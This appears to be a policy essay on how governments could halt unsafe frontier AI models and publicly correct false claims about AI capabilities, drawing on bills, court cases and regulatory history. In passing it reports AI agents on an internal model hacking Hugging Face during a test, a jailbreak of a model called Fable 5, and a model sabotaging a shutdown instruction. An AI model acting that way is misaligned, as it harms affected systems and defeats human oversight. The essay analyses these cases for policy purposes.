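Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Amodei called for such a power in an essay a few days before Lutnick's letter arrived, and Anthropic set out how it might work in its policy framework of June 2026. The company presents the details as options for legislators to combine. In the most restrained version, a government agency could act only on one of four violations:

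- the developer failed to complete or publish a required report or independent evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly
- the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards on

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It would have to ask a court to impose any of these. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could first get a provisional order, which would lapse after a set time unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold all similarly capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions through a fast-track review.

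Under these rules, Lutnick probably could not have halted Fable 5. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger or on a phone call from Jassy, and no evaluator had reported a significant risk of catastrophe. Because the rules require equal treatment, he would also have had to explain why GPT-5.5 could stay on sale if it found the same flaws.

That restraint is also the design's main weakness. If every evaluator missed a danger and the agency's own scientists discovered it, the agency could do nothing until an evaluator or the company changed its mind. Yet it could seek to block a harmless model because the developer missed a reporting deadline. An agency with its own testers should be able to rely on their results if it publishes them and a court can examine them. A government evaluator, which Anthropic sees as a later possibility, would partly solve the problem.

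In the framework, Anthropic also does not say whether the blocking power would cover models that a company uses only internally, though it wants developers to assess the risks of internal use in their reports. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". Anthropic writes elsewhere in the framework of "internal deployments", so an agency could argue that "deployed" covers a model that only the company's staff can use, and a company fighting an order would argue that it does not. This matters in practice because most of the agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model.

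### Emergency orders in Congress

Two bills introduced on July 23 would give the federal government a power to halt AI systems specifically. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close the gap in Anthropic's framework by covering a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The commerce secretary could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", where a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

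The bill would require more evidence for longer orders. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of fact and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding based on the latest evidence. Every order would have to state what would end it. The developer could request a hearing, where the secretary would have to hand over the evidence and show that it was adequate. The bill would also bar the government from using any other law, such as export controls, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

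However, until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The secretary would have to publish only final orders. An 18-day suspension like the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge reviewing it or the public learning the reasons, but Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

To act against Fable 5 under the bill, Lutnick would also have had to tie Amazon's findings to a possible disaster and, normally, give Anthropic a chance to repair the model first. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would also stop states from imposing new duties, such as audits and incident reports, on AI developers to address catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws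 as targets of this provision.

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown only after an incident. Examples include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

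Waiting for an incident makes a mistaken halt less likely, since officials would be responding to something that had happened, but it also means that a halt could not prevent the first disaster. The bill would not have covered Fable 5, because a jailbreak that nobody had yet misused would not count as an incident. The bill's sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill might not have covered that attack either, because it exempts whatever happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's models were taking a test at the time.

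### How sure must a government be?

Suppose that 1,000 models come under suspicion, perhaps because outside researchers have reported jailbreaks, and that 100 of them are dangerous. A government test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 47% chance (80 in 170) of being dangerous. The test is reasonably good, but more than half of its alarms are false because there are nine times as many safe models as dangerous ones.

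Whether 47% is enough depends on the losses a halt would cause and the harm it would prevent. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm a halt would prevent if it is, and C the losses the halt would cause, then the halt prevents p × H of harm on average. It is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/H.

Here are two measures with invented figures:

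| Measure | Cost (C) | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous (H) | Chance of danger needed (C/H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week halt, during which testers check the model and the company repairs it | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | 5% |
| Permanent ban | $10 billion | $20 billion | 50% |

On these figures, suspicion alone justifies the short halt, because one suspected model in ten is dangerous and the threshold is 5%. If the model then passes the test, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2.4% (20 missed models out of the 830 that pass), and the government should lift the halt. If it fails, the chance rises to 47%. That is easily enough to keep the model off the market until the company repairs it, but not quite enough for a ban. A second positive result from an independent test would raise the chance to about 88% and would justify a ban if the company still had not repaired the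 model.

A halt does not need less evidence simply because it is short. If harm builds up at a steady rate, halving the length of a halt halves both its cost and the harm it prevents, so the threshold stays the same. The short halt in the example has a low threshold because people use the two weeks to test and repair the model. If nobody did, the halt might prevent only $1 billion of harm, by delaying it, and the threshold would be 50%, the same as for the ban. A provisional order should therefore specify a test or repair as well as an expiry date.

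The answer also depends heavily on how many suspected models are dangerous in the first place. The same test gives very different results if that share changes:

| Share of suspected models that are dangerous | Chance of danger after one positive test | After two independent positives | After one negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 77% | 96% | 9% |

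If a government acts on every rumour, the first row applies, and the model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous after two positive tests. If it acts only on detailed reports from competent researchers, the third row may apply. In that case, the chance of danger after one negative test would still be at least 5%, which is enough for a short halt, so the testers would have to run another test.

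The rule assumes that a model is either dangerous or safe, although models are dangerous to different degrees. It also assumes that officials know the test's error rates and the share of dangerous models, neither of which anyone knows with much confidence for frontier AI. Two tests may miss the same dangerous models, in which case the second adds less than the table implies. The rule also measures lost lives and lost sales on a single scale and compares only average losses, although many people would pay extra to avoid even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

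The harm from a halt is also easy to underestimate. Defenders lose their tools, and customers lose confidence that an American model will still be available next month. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards other countries' products, even inferior ones. If companies learn that reporting a weakness to officials can lead to a shutdown, they may report less, leaving the government with less evidence next time.

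Finally, the rule compares a halt with doing nothing, but governments usually have less disruptive options. Rasser proposes matching the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and closer monitoring, a moderate one for limits on who can use the model, and only an acute threat for an emergency order. A new agency would have 72 hours to check the reported problem and 30 days to issue a written decision, and any restriction would lapse if the agency missed the deadline. Officials should ask how much more harm a halt would prevent than the next less disruptive measure, and whether that difference justifies the additional disruption.

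In the Fable 5 case, both sides accepted that the jailbreak was real. They disagreed mainly about H, the harm that a halt would prevent. If Amazon had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, H was enormous, and even a small chance of misuse could justify a halt. If an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or a downloadable Chinese model, withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent almost no harm, and even certainty about the jailbreak could not justify a halt.

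Anthropic has since proposed judging jailbreaks on four criteria that would help separate these cases: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By the company's own description, Amazon's technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It would therefore score low on the first two criteria, but perhaps high on the last.

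Officials could have checked the first criterion quickly by giving Amazon's prompts to GPT-5.5 and a few other models. A halt of several days while CAISI did this would have been fairly easy to defend. To justify keeping Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, the government needed a result from such a test, and it did not publish one.

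## How should a government tell the public that a claim is false?

Most false claims about AI give a government no reason to halt anything. When a company overstates its product's accuracy and people buy or invest in it as a result, the most useful thing an official can do is correct the record. American law already covers many such claims if the person making them is selling something.

### Evidence before advertising

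The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they publish it. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1984), the evidence needed depends on the product, the type of claim, the cost of getting evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have at least those tests. A company that finds its evidence only after making a claim has still broken the law, though the FTC may not pursue the case if the claim turns out to be true.

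The FTC needs to show only that a company never had adequate evidence for the ability it advertised. This rule suits AI because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that had exaggerated what their AI could do or sold AI tools for deceiving people. Lina Khan, then its chair, said the cases made clear that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". One of the companies, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the service's abilities or hired any lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn subscribers about the service's limitations, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Enforcement Sweep Targets ‘Fever Pitch’ of AI Scams*.

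A later case involved a measurable claim. Workado advertised its program for telling AI-generated text from human writing as 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, the program was right about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 98% also covered human writing. But even if the program had identified every human text correctly, it would have scored only about 77% on an equal mix of human writing and non-academic AI-generated text.

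The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was "false or misleading or was not substantiated", and Workado settled, so no one had to determine which of these was true. The final order of August 28, 2025, bars the company from making accuracy claims without good evidence, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado also had to email customers about the settlement. What counts as good evidence for such claims is still unsettled, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025).

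In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order in one of the Operation AI Comply cases. The order had banned Rytr from offering a tool that wrote product reviews, because customers could use it to post fake ones. The agency said that the facts it had alleged did not break the law and that the order burdened innovation (Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). The FTC had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its AI could do, so the reversal did not change the rule on evidence.

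Under Republican leadership, the FTC has continued to bring cases over exaggerated claims. In May 2026 it accused Cox Media Group of making false claims about an AI-related advertising service. DLA Piper (2026) reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Congress in April that such cases help the AI market grow.

### Investors and catastrophic risk

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In March 2024 it announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. It found that Delphia had falsely said its AI used clients' personal data to help choose investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying its voice system for drive-through restaurants removed the need for human order-takers. People had to step in on the vast majority of orders. That April, the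 SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that contract workers did the shopping by hand and that the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

Investigators could settle such cases from company records and staff interviews, without having to find the limits of a frontier model.

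California's SB 53 covers some statements that aren't meant to sell anything. It bars developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Because the wording isn't limited to reassurances, a company that knowingly exaggerated a catastrophic danger might also break the law. New York's RAISE Act has a similar ban. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposed a narrower federal ban on false statements about required evaluations, required disclosures and compliance with a safety framework.

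### Claims that these laws miss

Many disputed dramatic claims fall outside all of these laws. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the "most intelligent" model in the world, which an American court would probably treat as puffery, meaning praise too vague to prove or disprove. A statement of opinion is usually misleading in the legal sense only if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or leaves out important facts about its basis. American securities law also protects many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits if they include meaningful warnings.

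Remarks in interviews are harder to classify. A chief executive's remark on a podcast can break securities law if it misleads investors, but it may not count as advertising. SB 53 could cover it only if the remark concerned catastrophic risk.

These laws generally don't apply to people who sell nothing. An academic who wrongly assures legislators that a model is harmless, or a campaigner who wrongly calls it a weapon, may do as much damage as a company that exaggerates. Punishing either would raise serious free-speech problems, but a government could still publish evidence that they were mistaken.

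Even where the law applies, it can be slow. According to National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026), the FTC's August 2025 complaint against Air AI concerned promises to customers dating back to at least February 2023. The settlement came in March 2026, three years after those early promises. A frontier developer would have replaced its model many times in that period. The company's operators could not pay most of the $18 million judgment, so they will pay $50,000, CFO Dive reported. The FTC also rarely discloses an investigation into an advertiser's evidence before completing it, so the public may hear nothing until then.

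### Publicity as a power of its own

A public verifier could publish what it found without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FDA has had a similar power since 1938. It can publicise information about foods, drugs and cosmetics in cases of "imminent danger to health or gross deception of the consumer". In the 1950s it used this power to warn the public that the Hoxsey treatment for cancer was worthless. The Hoxsey clinic sued, and in 1957 a federal court held that the FDA did not have to give the clinic a hearing before issuing the warning.

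Such a warning is an example of adverse publicity, an official statement that damages a named company's reputation or sales, whether or not a penalty follows. *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (Gellhorn, 1973) studied how American agencies used it and found few rules to prevent its misuse.

His best-known example is the cranberry scare. On November 9, 1959, Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, urged the public not to buy cranberries from Washington and Oregon, because they might contain a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. He had no evidence against cranberries from other states, but he would not call them safe, and he told a reporter he would not be eating any that Thanksgiving. Most of the country did the same. The government later cleared 99% of the crop and paid growers about $9 million in compensation.

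A justified warning can be just as destructive. In 1971 the FDA found that a man had died of botulism after eating Bon Vivant vichyssoise, and it recalled 6,444 cans from the same batch. After finding many other suspect cans, it extended the recall to everything the company made. The company filed for bankruptcy within a month. Only five cans turned out to contain the toxin, all from the original batch. The warning also hurt a competitor, Crosse & Blackwell, whose vichyssoise sales fell 25 to 30% that month.

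The secrecy around the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking made its evidence seem newer than it was. The report was right that smoking causes lung cancer, and it made clear that its committee had reviewed earlier studies and done no experiments. But the committee kept its records in locked underground vaults, and officials gave reporters copies of the report in a room they could not leave until after a press conference. Many people came away believing that the government had found new proof.

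Once an agency has established its legal authority to speak, Gellhorn suggests that it consider whether the public needs the statement, whether something less harmful would work as well, how likely the statement is to be accurate and effective, and how much unwarranted harm it might do. An AI company could often provide the less harmful alternative by correcting its own claim, as OpenAI's Kevin Weil did when he withdrew his announcement about the Erdős problems. If the correction is as prominent as the original claim, the government may have little to add.

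Gellhorn's work led to formal advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures. ACUS's *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973) says that agencies should stick to facts, avoid disparaging language and prominently disclose when a statement has a limited basis. President Trump's posts calling AI risk a hoax would fail all three.

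*Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (Cortez, 2011) reports that most agencies never adopted such standards, with the FDA and FTC as the main exceptions. In more than two dozen lawsuits over adverse publicity, Cortez found that courts were very reluctant to intervene, because they usually review only an agency's final decisions and tend not to count a press release as one. He wants Congress to let courts review publicity that an agency uses as a punishment. A law creating a public verifier could, from the outset, give anyone the verifier names a right to challenge its finding in court.

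### Notice, comment and retraction

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) already works under strict rules of this kind. It must follow section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act before it publishes information that would let the public identify a product's manufacturer. The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* sets out the procedure.

The CPSC must normally send the manufacturer a summary at least 15 days before publication and give it a chance to comment. The manufacturer can have its comments published alongside the information. The CPSC must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances. If the manufacturer says a document is inaccurate and the CPSC still wants to publish it, the CPSC must give at least five more days' notice, and the manufacturer can ask a federal court to block publication.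 The court can block it only if the CPSC failed to take those reasonable steps. If the CPSC publishes something inaccurate or misleading that damages a company or a product's reputation for safety, it must take reasonable steps to retract it in a manner "equivalent" to the original publication.

The CPSC can shorten both notice periods if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require it. It doesn't need to give notice at all if, for example, it has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule.

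Congress cut the main notice period in section 6(b) from 30 days to 15 in 2008, but critics say the section still delays warnings. *Delay and Secrecy* (2019), by the consumer group Public Citizen, calls the process laborious and says it keeps critical safety information from the public. Alexander Hoehn-Saric, then chair of the CPSC, argued for repeal, saying that section 6(b) "often prevents" timely warnings, according to LexBlog's *CPSC Initiates Proposed Rulemaking on Information Disclosure Procedures* (2023).

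Defenders reply that manufacturers have no veto and that the CPSC can waive the notice periods in an emergency, as Product Safety Letter points out. LexBlog's *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information* (2019) defends the protections after the CPSC mistakenly disclosed sensitive information.

The CPSC doesn't legally need a manufacturer's consent to publish a warning, but an agency that fears a lawsuit may negotiate as if it did. The CPSC can publish over a company's objections when it is determined to. In April 2021, it warned parents about Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after a child died. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, then recalled the machine 18 days later and apologised.

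A public verifier should copy the duty of accuracy, the right to comment and the equivalent retraction, but the notice periods are too long for AI. Even without a lawsuit, a disputed finding could take at least 20 days to appear, about a third of the average time between a leading company's releases.

### Three findings and how to word them

A verifier that says only "false" will often claim more than it knows. The table shows how a verifier could word three findings about Tern 3, a fictional model whose maker says it can repair software and break into networks.

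| Finding | When to use it | Wording | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim | "Tern 3 repaired 64% of the flaws we gave it. The company had claimed 90%." | A different version might reach 90% |
| Unsupported | The claimant's evidence does not establish the claim | "The company showed us one successful repair. This does not tell us how often Tern 3 succeeds." | The claim itself |
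| Not reproduced | The verifier tried and did not see the ability | "Tern 3 failed to break into our test network in 50 attempts. It could still succeed up to 7% of the time." | The claim itself, if the company said only that it can happen |

The FTC draws a similar line between false claims and claims that lack evidence. Advertising law has no equivalent of "not reproduced", because the advertiser must have the evidence. In settlements such as Workado's, the agency can allege both that a claim is false and that it lacks evidence, without choosing between the two. That is reasonable when the goal is to stop the advertising, but a verifier has to choose, because a reader who hears that a claim was "false or unsupported" doesn't know whether the product works.

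Many readers will take "unsupported" to mean "false". The 1964 smoking report stated its limits, but newspapers still misreported what it was based on, so stating a limitation deep in the report is not enough. Social media makes this worse because short posts are easy to misread, as Cortez notes. The verifier should put the main limitation in its headline and write its own social media post, such as "We could not confirm this claim, but we have not shown that it is false."

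A government should also speak through one office. Gellhorn found that most of the legitimate complaints he heard about the FTC arose from staff answering reporters' questions without preparation.

### A sample notice

A notice about Tern 3 might look like this. The company, Marlow Systems, is invented too.

> **Finding on a public claim about Tern 3, March 30**
>
> On March 2, Marlow Systems said that Tern 3 "repairs nine in ten serious software flaws without human help". Our test refuted this claim for open-source software. Tern 3 repaired 128 of the 200 serious flaws we gave it, or 64%. This does not mean that the product is unsafe or useless. We tested the model on sale on March 9, with the tools and settings that the company recommends, and checked the hash of its weights on the company's premises. We chose the flaws from open-source programs, kept them secret from the company, and gave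 Tern 3 one attempt at each. We counted a repair as successful if it removed the flaw and the program still worked. The true rate for flaws like these is probably between 57% and 71%. Extra computing power might raise it slightly, since Tern 3 repaired two more flaws when we doubled the limit for 50 of them. We did not test software that companies keep private. Marlow Systems says that Tern 3 repaired 55 of 60 flaws that customers had reported, and that these are more typical of everyday work. However, repairs for 41 of those 60 flaws were already public when the company trained Tern 3, so the model may have memorised them. We are withholding our 200 flaws so that we can use them again, but an outside reviewer has examined them. We will review this finding on June 15, or earlier if the company submits a new version.

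The notice doesn't say that Marlow Systems lied, because the company's engineers may have believed their own figure, and a test of the model can't show whether they did. If the verifier suspects fraud, it can refer the case to the FTC or the SEC, which can demand emails and question staff.

After a smaller test, the verifier would have needed weaker wording. Seven repairs in ten attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of 90%, so the verifier could only have called the claim unsupported, not false.

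If the person making the claim isn't selling anything, the notice could quote the claim without naming them. The public needs to know whether the claim is true, and naming a blogger or a graduate student could seriously harm them for little benefit. Naming makes more sense for a prominent figure whose claim is already shaping a law.

### How long should a company have to respond?

Five working days would be a sensible default for a company to review the draft before publication. A company that took part in the test already knows the method and needs time only to check the draft for mistakes, mark trade secrets and write a reply. If it wants to run its own study, the verifier can add the results later. The deadline should hold even if the company doesn't answer, and the company should have no say over the wording of the finding.

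The company should have less time to reply when people are about to act on the claim. If a hospital group will decide on Thursday whether to replace its triage nurses with a chatbot, a correction the following week is of little use. The verifier could then allow 48 hours and explain the short deadline in the notice. If people are in immediate danger, the verifier should publish at once and add the company's reply when it arrives.

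Delay lets the original claim keep circulating while the company considers its response. But a verifier should not announce doubts about a claim before it has a result, because an unresolved suspicion can hurt an honest company almost as much as an adverse finding. ACUS's *Agency Information Dissemination in the Internet Era* (2015), a draft recommendation, advises agencies not to publicise preliminary investigations unless a law requires it or the public interest supports it.

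### Findings that move share prices

Cortez warns that share prices can fall sharply on news of even a preliminary investigation. A finding that a company's best-known claim is false could do much more damage. To the extent that investors paid more for the shares because they believed the claim, the fall corrects a mistake, and the verifier should not soften or postpone its finding to prevent it.

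The verifier should try to prevent unfair trading. Anyone who sees the draft finding, including the company's executives, could profit by selling shares before publication. The verifier should keep a list of everyone with access, ban its staff and contractors from trading in AI companies, and require the company to restrict trading by those who see the draft. It should publish the finding to everyone at the same time, when the main stock market is closed. If the finding leaks, it should publish immediately with whatever reply it has received from the company.

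Ministers should not see findings early unless they have to prepare for an emergency. Britain's Office for National Statistics ended ministers' advance access to its figures in 2017, partly to protect public trust in them. Early access would also give ministers time to pressure the testers.

The government should also state which products the notice doesn't cover. Flemming refused to clear cranberries from other states, which hurt growers he had no evidence against. A vague warning about "AI coding tools" could hurt Marlow's competitors in the same way.

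### What to withhold

A verifier that confirms a dangerous ability may have details that would help an attacker. In its framework, Anthropic would let developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, public safety, the security of their models or national security, or to comply with the law. They could redact only as much as necessary and would have to note the nature of each redaction. A verifier could adopt these grounds and add some rules of its own:

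- Withhold the method before the finding. The public can usually learn that an attack works without learning how to carry it out.
- Give defenders what they need to protect themselves. If they have to know which product or algorithm is weak, name it, unless the name alone would let attackers reconstruct the method.
- Never withhold something only because it would embarrass the company, the government or the verifier.
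- Have someone outside the verifier examine the withheld material and state publicly whether it supports the finding.
- Publish a hash of the full report and a date for reconsidering its release.

Software researchers often give a vendor 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Ninety days is a reasonable starting point for repairable flaws, but it may be too short when millions of machines need replacing, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Britain and the United States confirmed in December 2026 without giving evidence.

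If a verifier publicly refutes every false claim but says nothing when a dangerous claim is true, attackers will learn to treat its silence as confirmation. It could avoid this by sometimes declining to comment on claims it has found to be false, but that would leave falsehoods uncorrected. It is usually better to confirm that the dangerous claim is true, without giving details, and publish advice for defenders at the same time. Where even that would be too dangerous, the verifier should say nothing about any claim of the same kind, true or false, until defenders are ready.

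### Correcting an official error

A verifier will sometimes be wrong. After the FDA warned the public about Stokely-Van Camp's green beans, which turned out to be harmless, the company lost millions of dollars and the agency lost credibility. A court order against repeating a mistaken statement does little good, because the original statement has already done most of the damage.

If the verifier's finding turns out to be wrong, the correction should reach the same people as the finding. If the verifier announced the finding at a press conference, it should hold another one, and if it posted the finding on social media, it should post the correction from the same account. It should keep the original notice online with the correction at the top, explain what went wrong and check whether the same error affected other findings. Staff who did not work on the original test should handle any complaint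 about the finding, since people are reluctant to find fault with their own work.

The Information Quality Act gives American agencies some general duties of this kind and lets people seek corrections to official information. But the government-wide guidelines exempt press releases, where a mistaken finding would do the most harm. A law creating a public verifier should apply these duties to the verifier's press releases too.

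It should also provide for compensation. The cranberry growers were compensated because they had enough political influence to persuade Congress, which a small AI company probably would not have. Gellhorn wanted Congress to change the law on suing the government so that victims of adverse publicity could claim damages routinely. But if the government had to pay for every honest error, the verifier might avoid difficult cases. A fair compromise would be to pay only when the verifier failed to take reasonable care, such as by testing the wrong version or ignoring a reply that pointed out the mistake.

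A finding can go out of date without having been wrong. If Marlow Systems releases a better version in May, the March notice is still true of the version it describes. The verifier should mark the notice as superseded instead of retracting it, and the review date ensures that someone checks whether it is still current.

### Should the public hear about true claims too?

A verifier should publish every completed test, including those that confirm a claim or leave it undetermined, so that outsiders can see which claims it chose to test and how often each kind turned out to be true. If it published only refutations, it would damage any company it named, and nobody could tell whether it was treating companies fairly. If it reported ten false claims from one company and none from a rival, the rival might be more honest, or the verifier might never have tested it. The verifier should hold back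 only findings that meet the rules for withholding, and it should publish a count of those each year when it can do so without revealing what they concern.

Confirmations also help people act on warnings, but companies will be tempted to use them as advertising. After the cranberry scare, growers could label their tested fruit as cleared by the US government, and quantum computing companies now cite their advancement in DARPA's programme similarly. A company may quote "confirmed by the government" and omit that the test covered only one version and one kind of task. The verifier should write a one-sentence summary that includes the main limitation, and require companies to quote it in full in any advertisement that mentions the finding. If a company misrepresents the finding to sell its product, the FTC can treat the advertisement like any other deceptive claim.

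## What are the main objections to giving a government these powers?

Many people who want someone to check claims about AI don't want a government to do it. Some expect officials to use the power against their critics. Others think government checks would protect the largest companies, restrict speech, or achieve little while anyone can download a capable model from abroad.

### Officials could punish their critics

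A company that needs official approval to release its product will agree to many demands to get it. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, expects the first demands to be sensible, such as guardrails against hacking, but a later administration could ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. His example is China, which made internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model respected "core socialist values", which turned the register into a licensing system.

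China censored the internet long before it had a register of algorithms, so its example is weak evidence about countries with independent courts. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic is much stronger evidence.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the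 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation rested on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

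| | Trial court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Statute | A defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Winner | Anthropic, on almost every claim | The government, by 2–1 |
| Did Anthropic fit the statute's definition of a risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes, by retaliating for speech and by giving Anthropic no hearing first | No |

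Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government's entire rationale was contained in a four-page memorandum, which relied on the claim that Anthropic would have a back door into Claude after delivery. The government later retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining rationale was that it did not trust Anthropic, largely because of what the memorandum called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Although officials had portrayed Anthropic as a sabotage risk, they kept negotiating with it after announcing the ban and told it "we are very close here".

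The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the designation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. It held that the 2018 act covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the act for "nefarious actors" who use deception, and she warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing to enforce contract terms that the department finds too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

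The government's best argument is that a military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). At the oral argument, two of the judges also worried that AI is unpredictable (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do, but they don't explain why a contractor should have to drop Claude for civilian work, and every supplier's models are unpredictable.

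In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

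Supporters of a public verifier can reply that these events happened without one. Officials used a procurement label in February and export controls in June because both gave them wide discretion. When the administration restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that summer, nobody, including the administration, knew what a model had to do to win approval, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). A law with published standards, equal treatment of similar models and fast court review would leave officials less discretion than they have now. Public evidence also makes a pretext harder to sustain, as the back door claim shows.

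Loesel would rather keep testing voluntary and leave it to CAISI. But OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 showed that a company may not feel free to refuse a request. Another remedy is the JAWBONE Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced in June 2026. It would let AI companies sue federal officials who coerce them into adding, changing or removing what their systems produce.

Congress could also put the tester under its own control, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The president can't dismiss the head of that office, who serves for 15 years. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a tester of this kind could publish findings but not issue halt orders. That limit wouldn't matter if a separate regulator could issue them.

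None of these remedies would be complete. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed a war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. A hostile official might not need to break the law or falsify a finding. He could have the verifier test every claim by a company he dislikes and none by its rivals.

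### Large companies could benefit from the rules

Tests cost a small developer about as much as a large one, and large developers have more say in how governments design the tests. Testing meant to restrain large developers could therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

The first part of this argument is weaker if the rules cover only frontier models. The computing for two assessments a year might cost about $800,000, which any company that trains a frontier model can afford. If the verifier paid for its own tests, the company would contribute mainly staff time.

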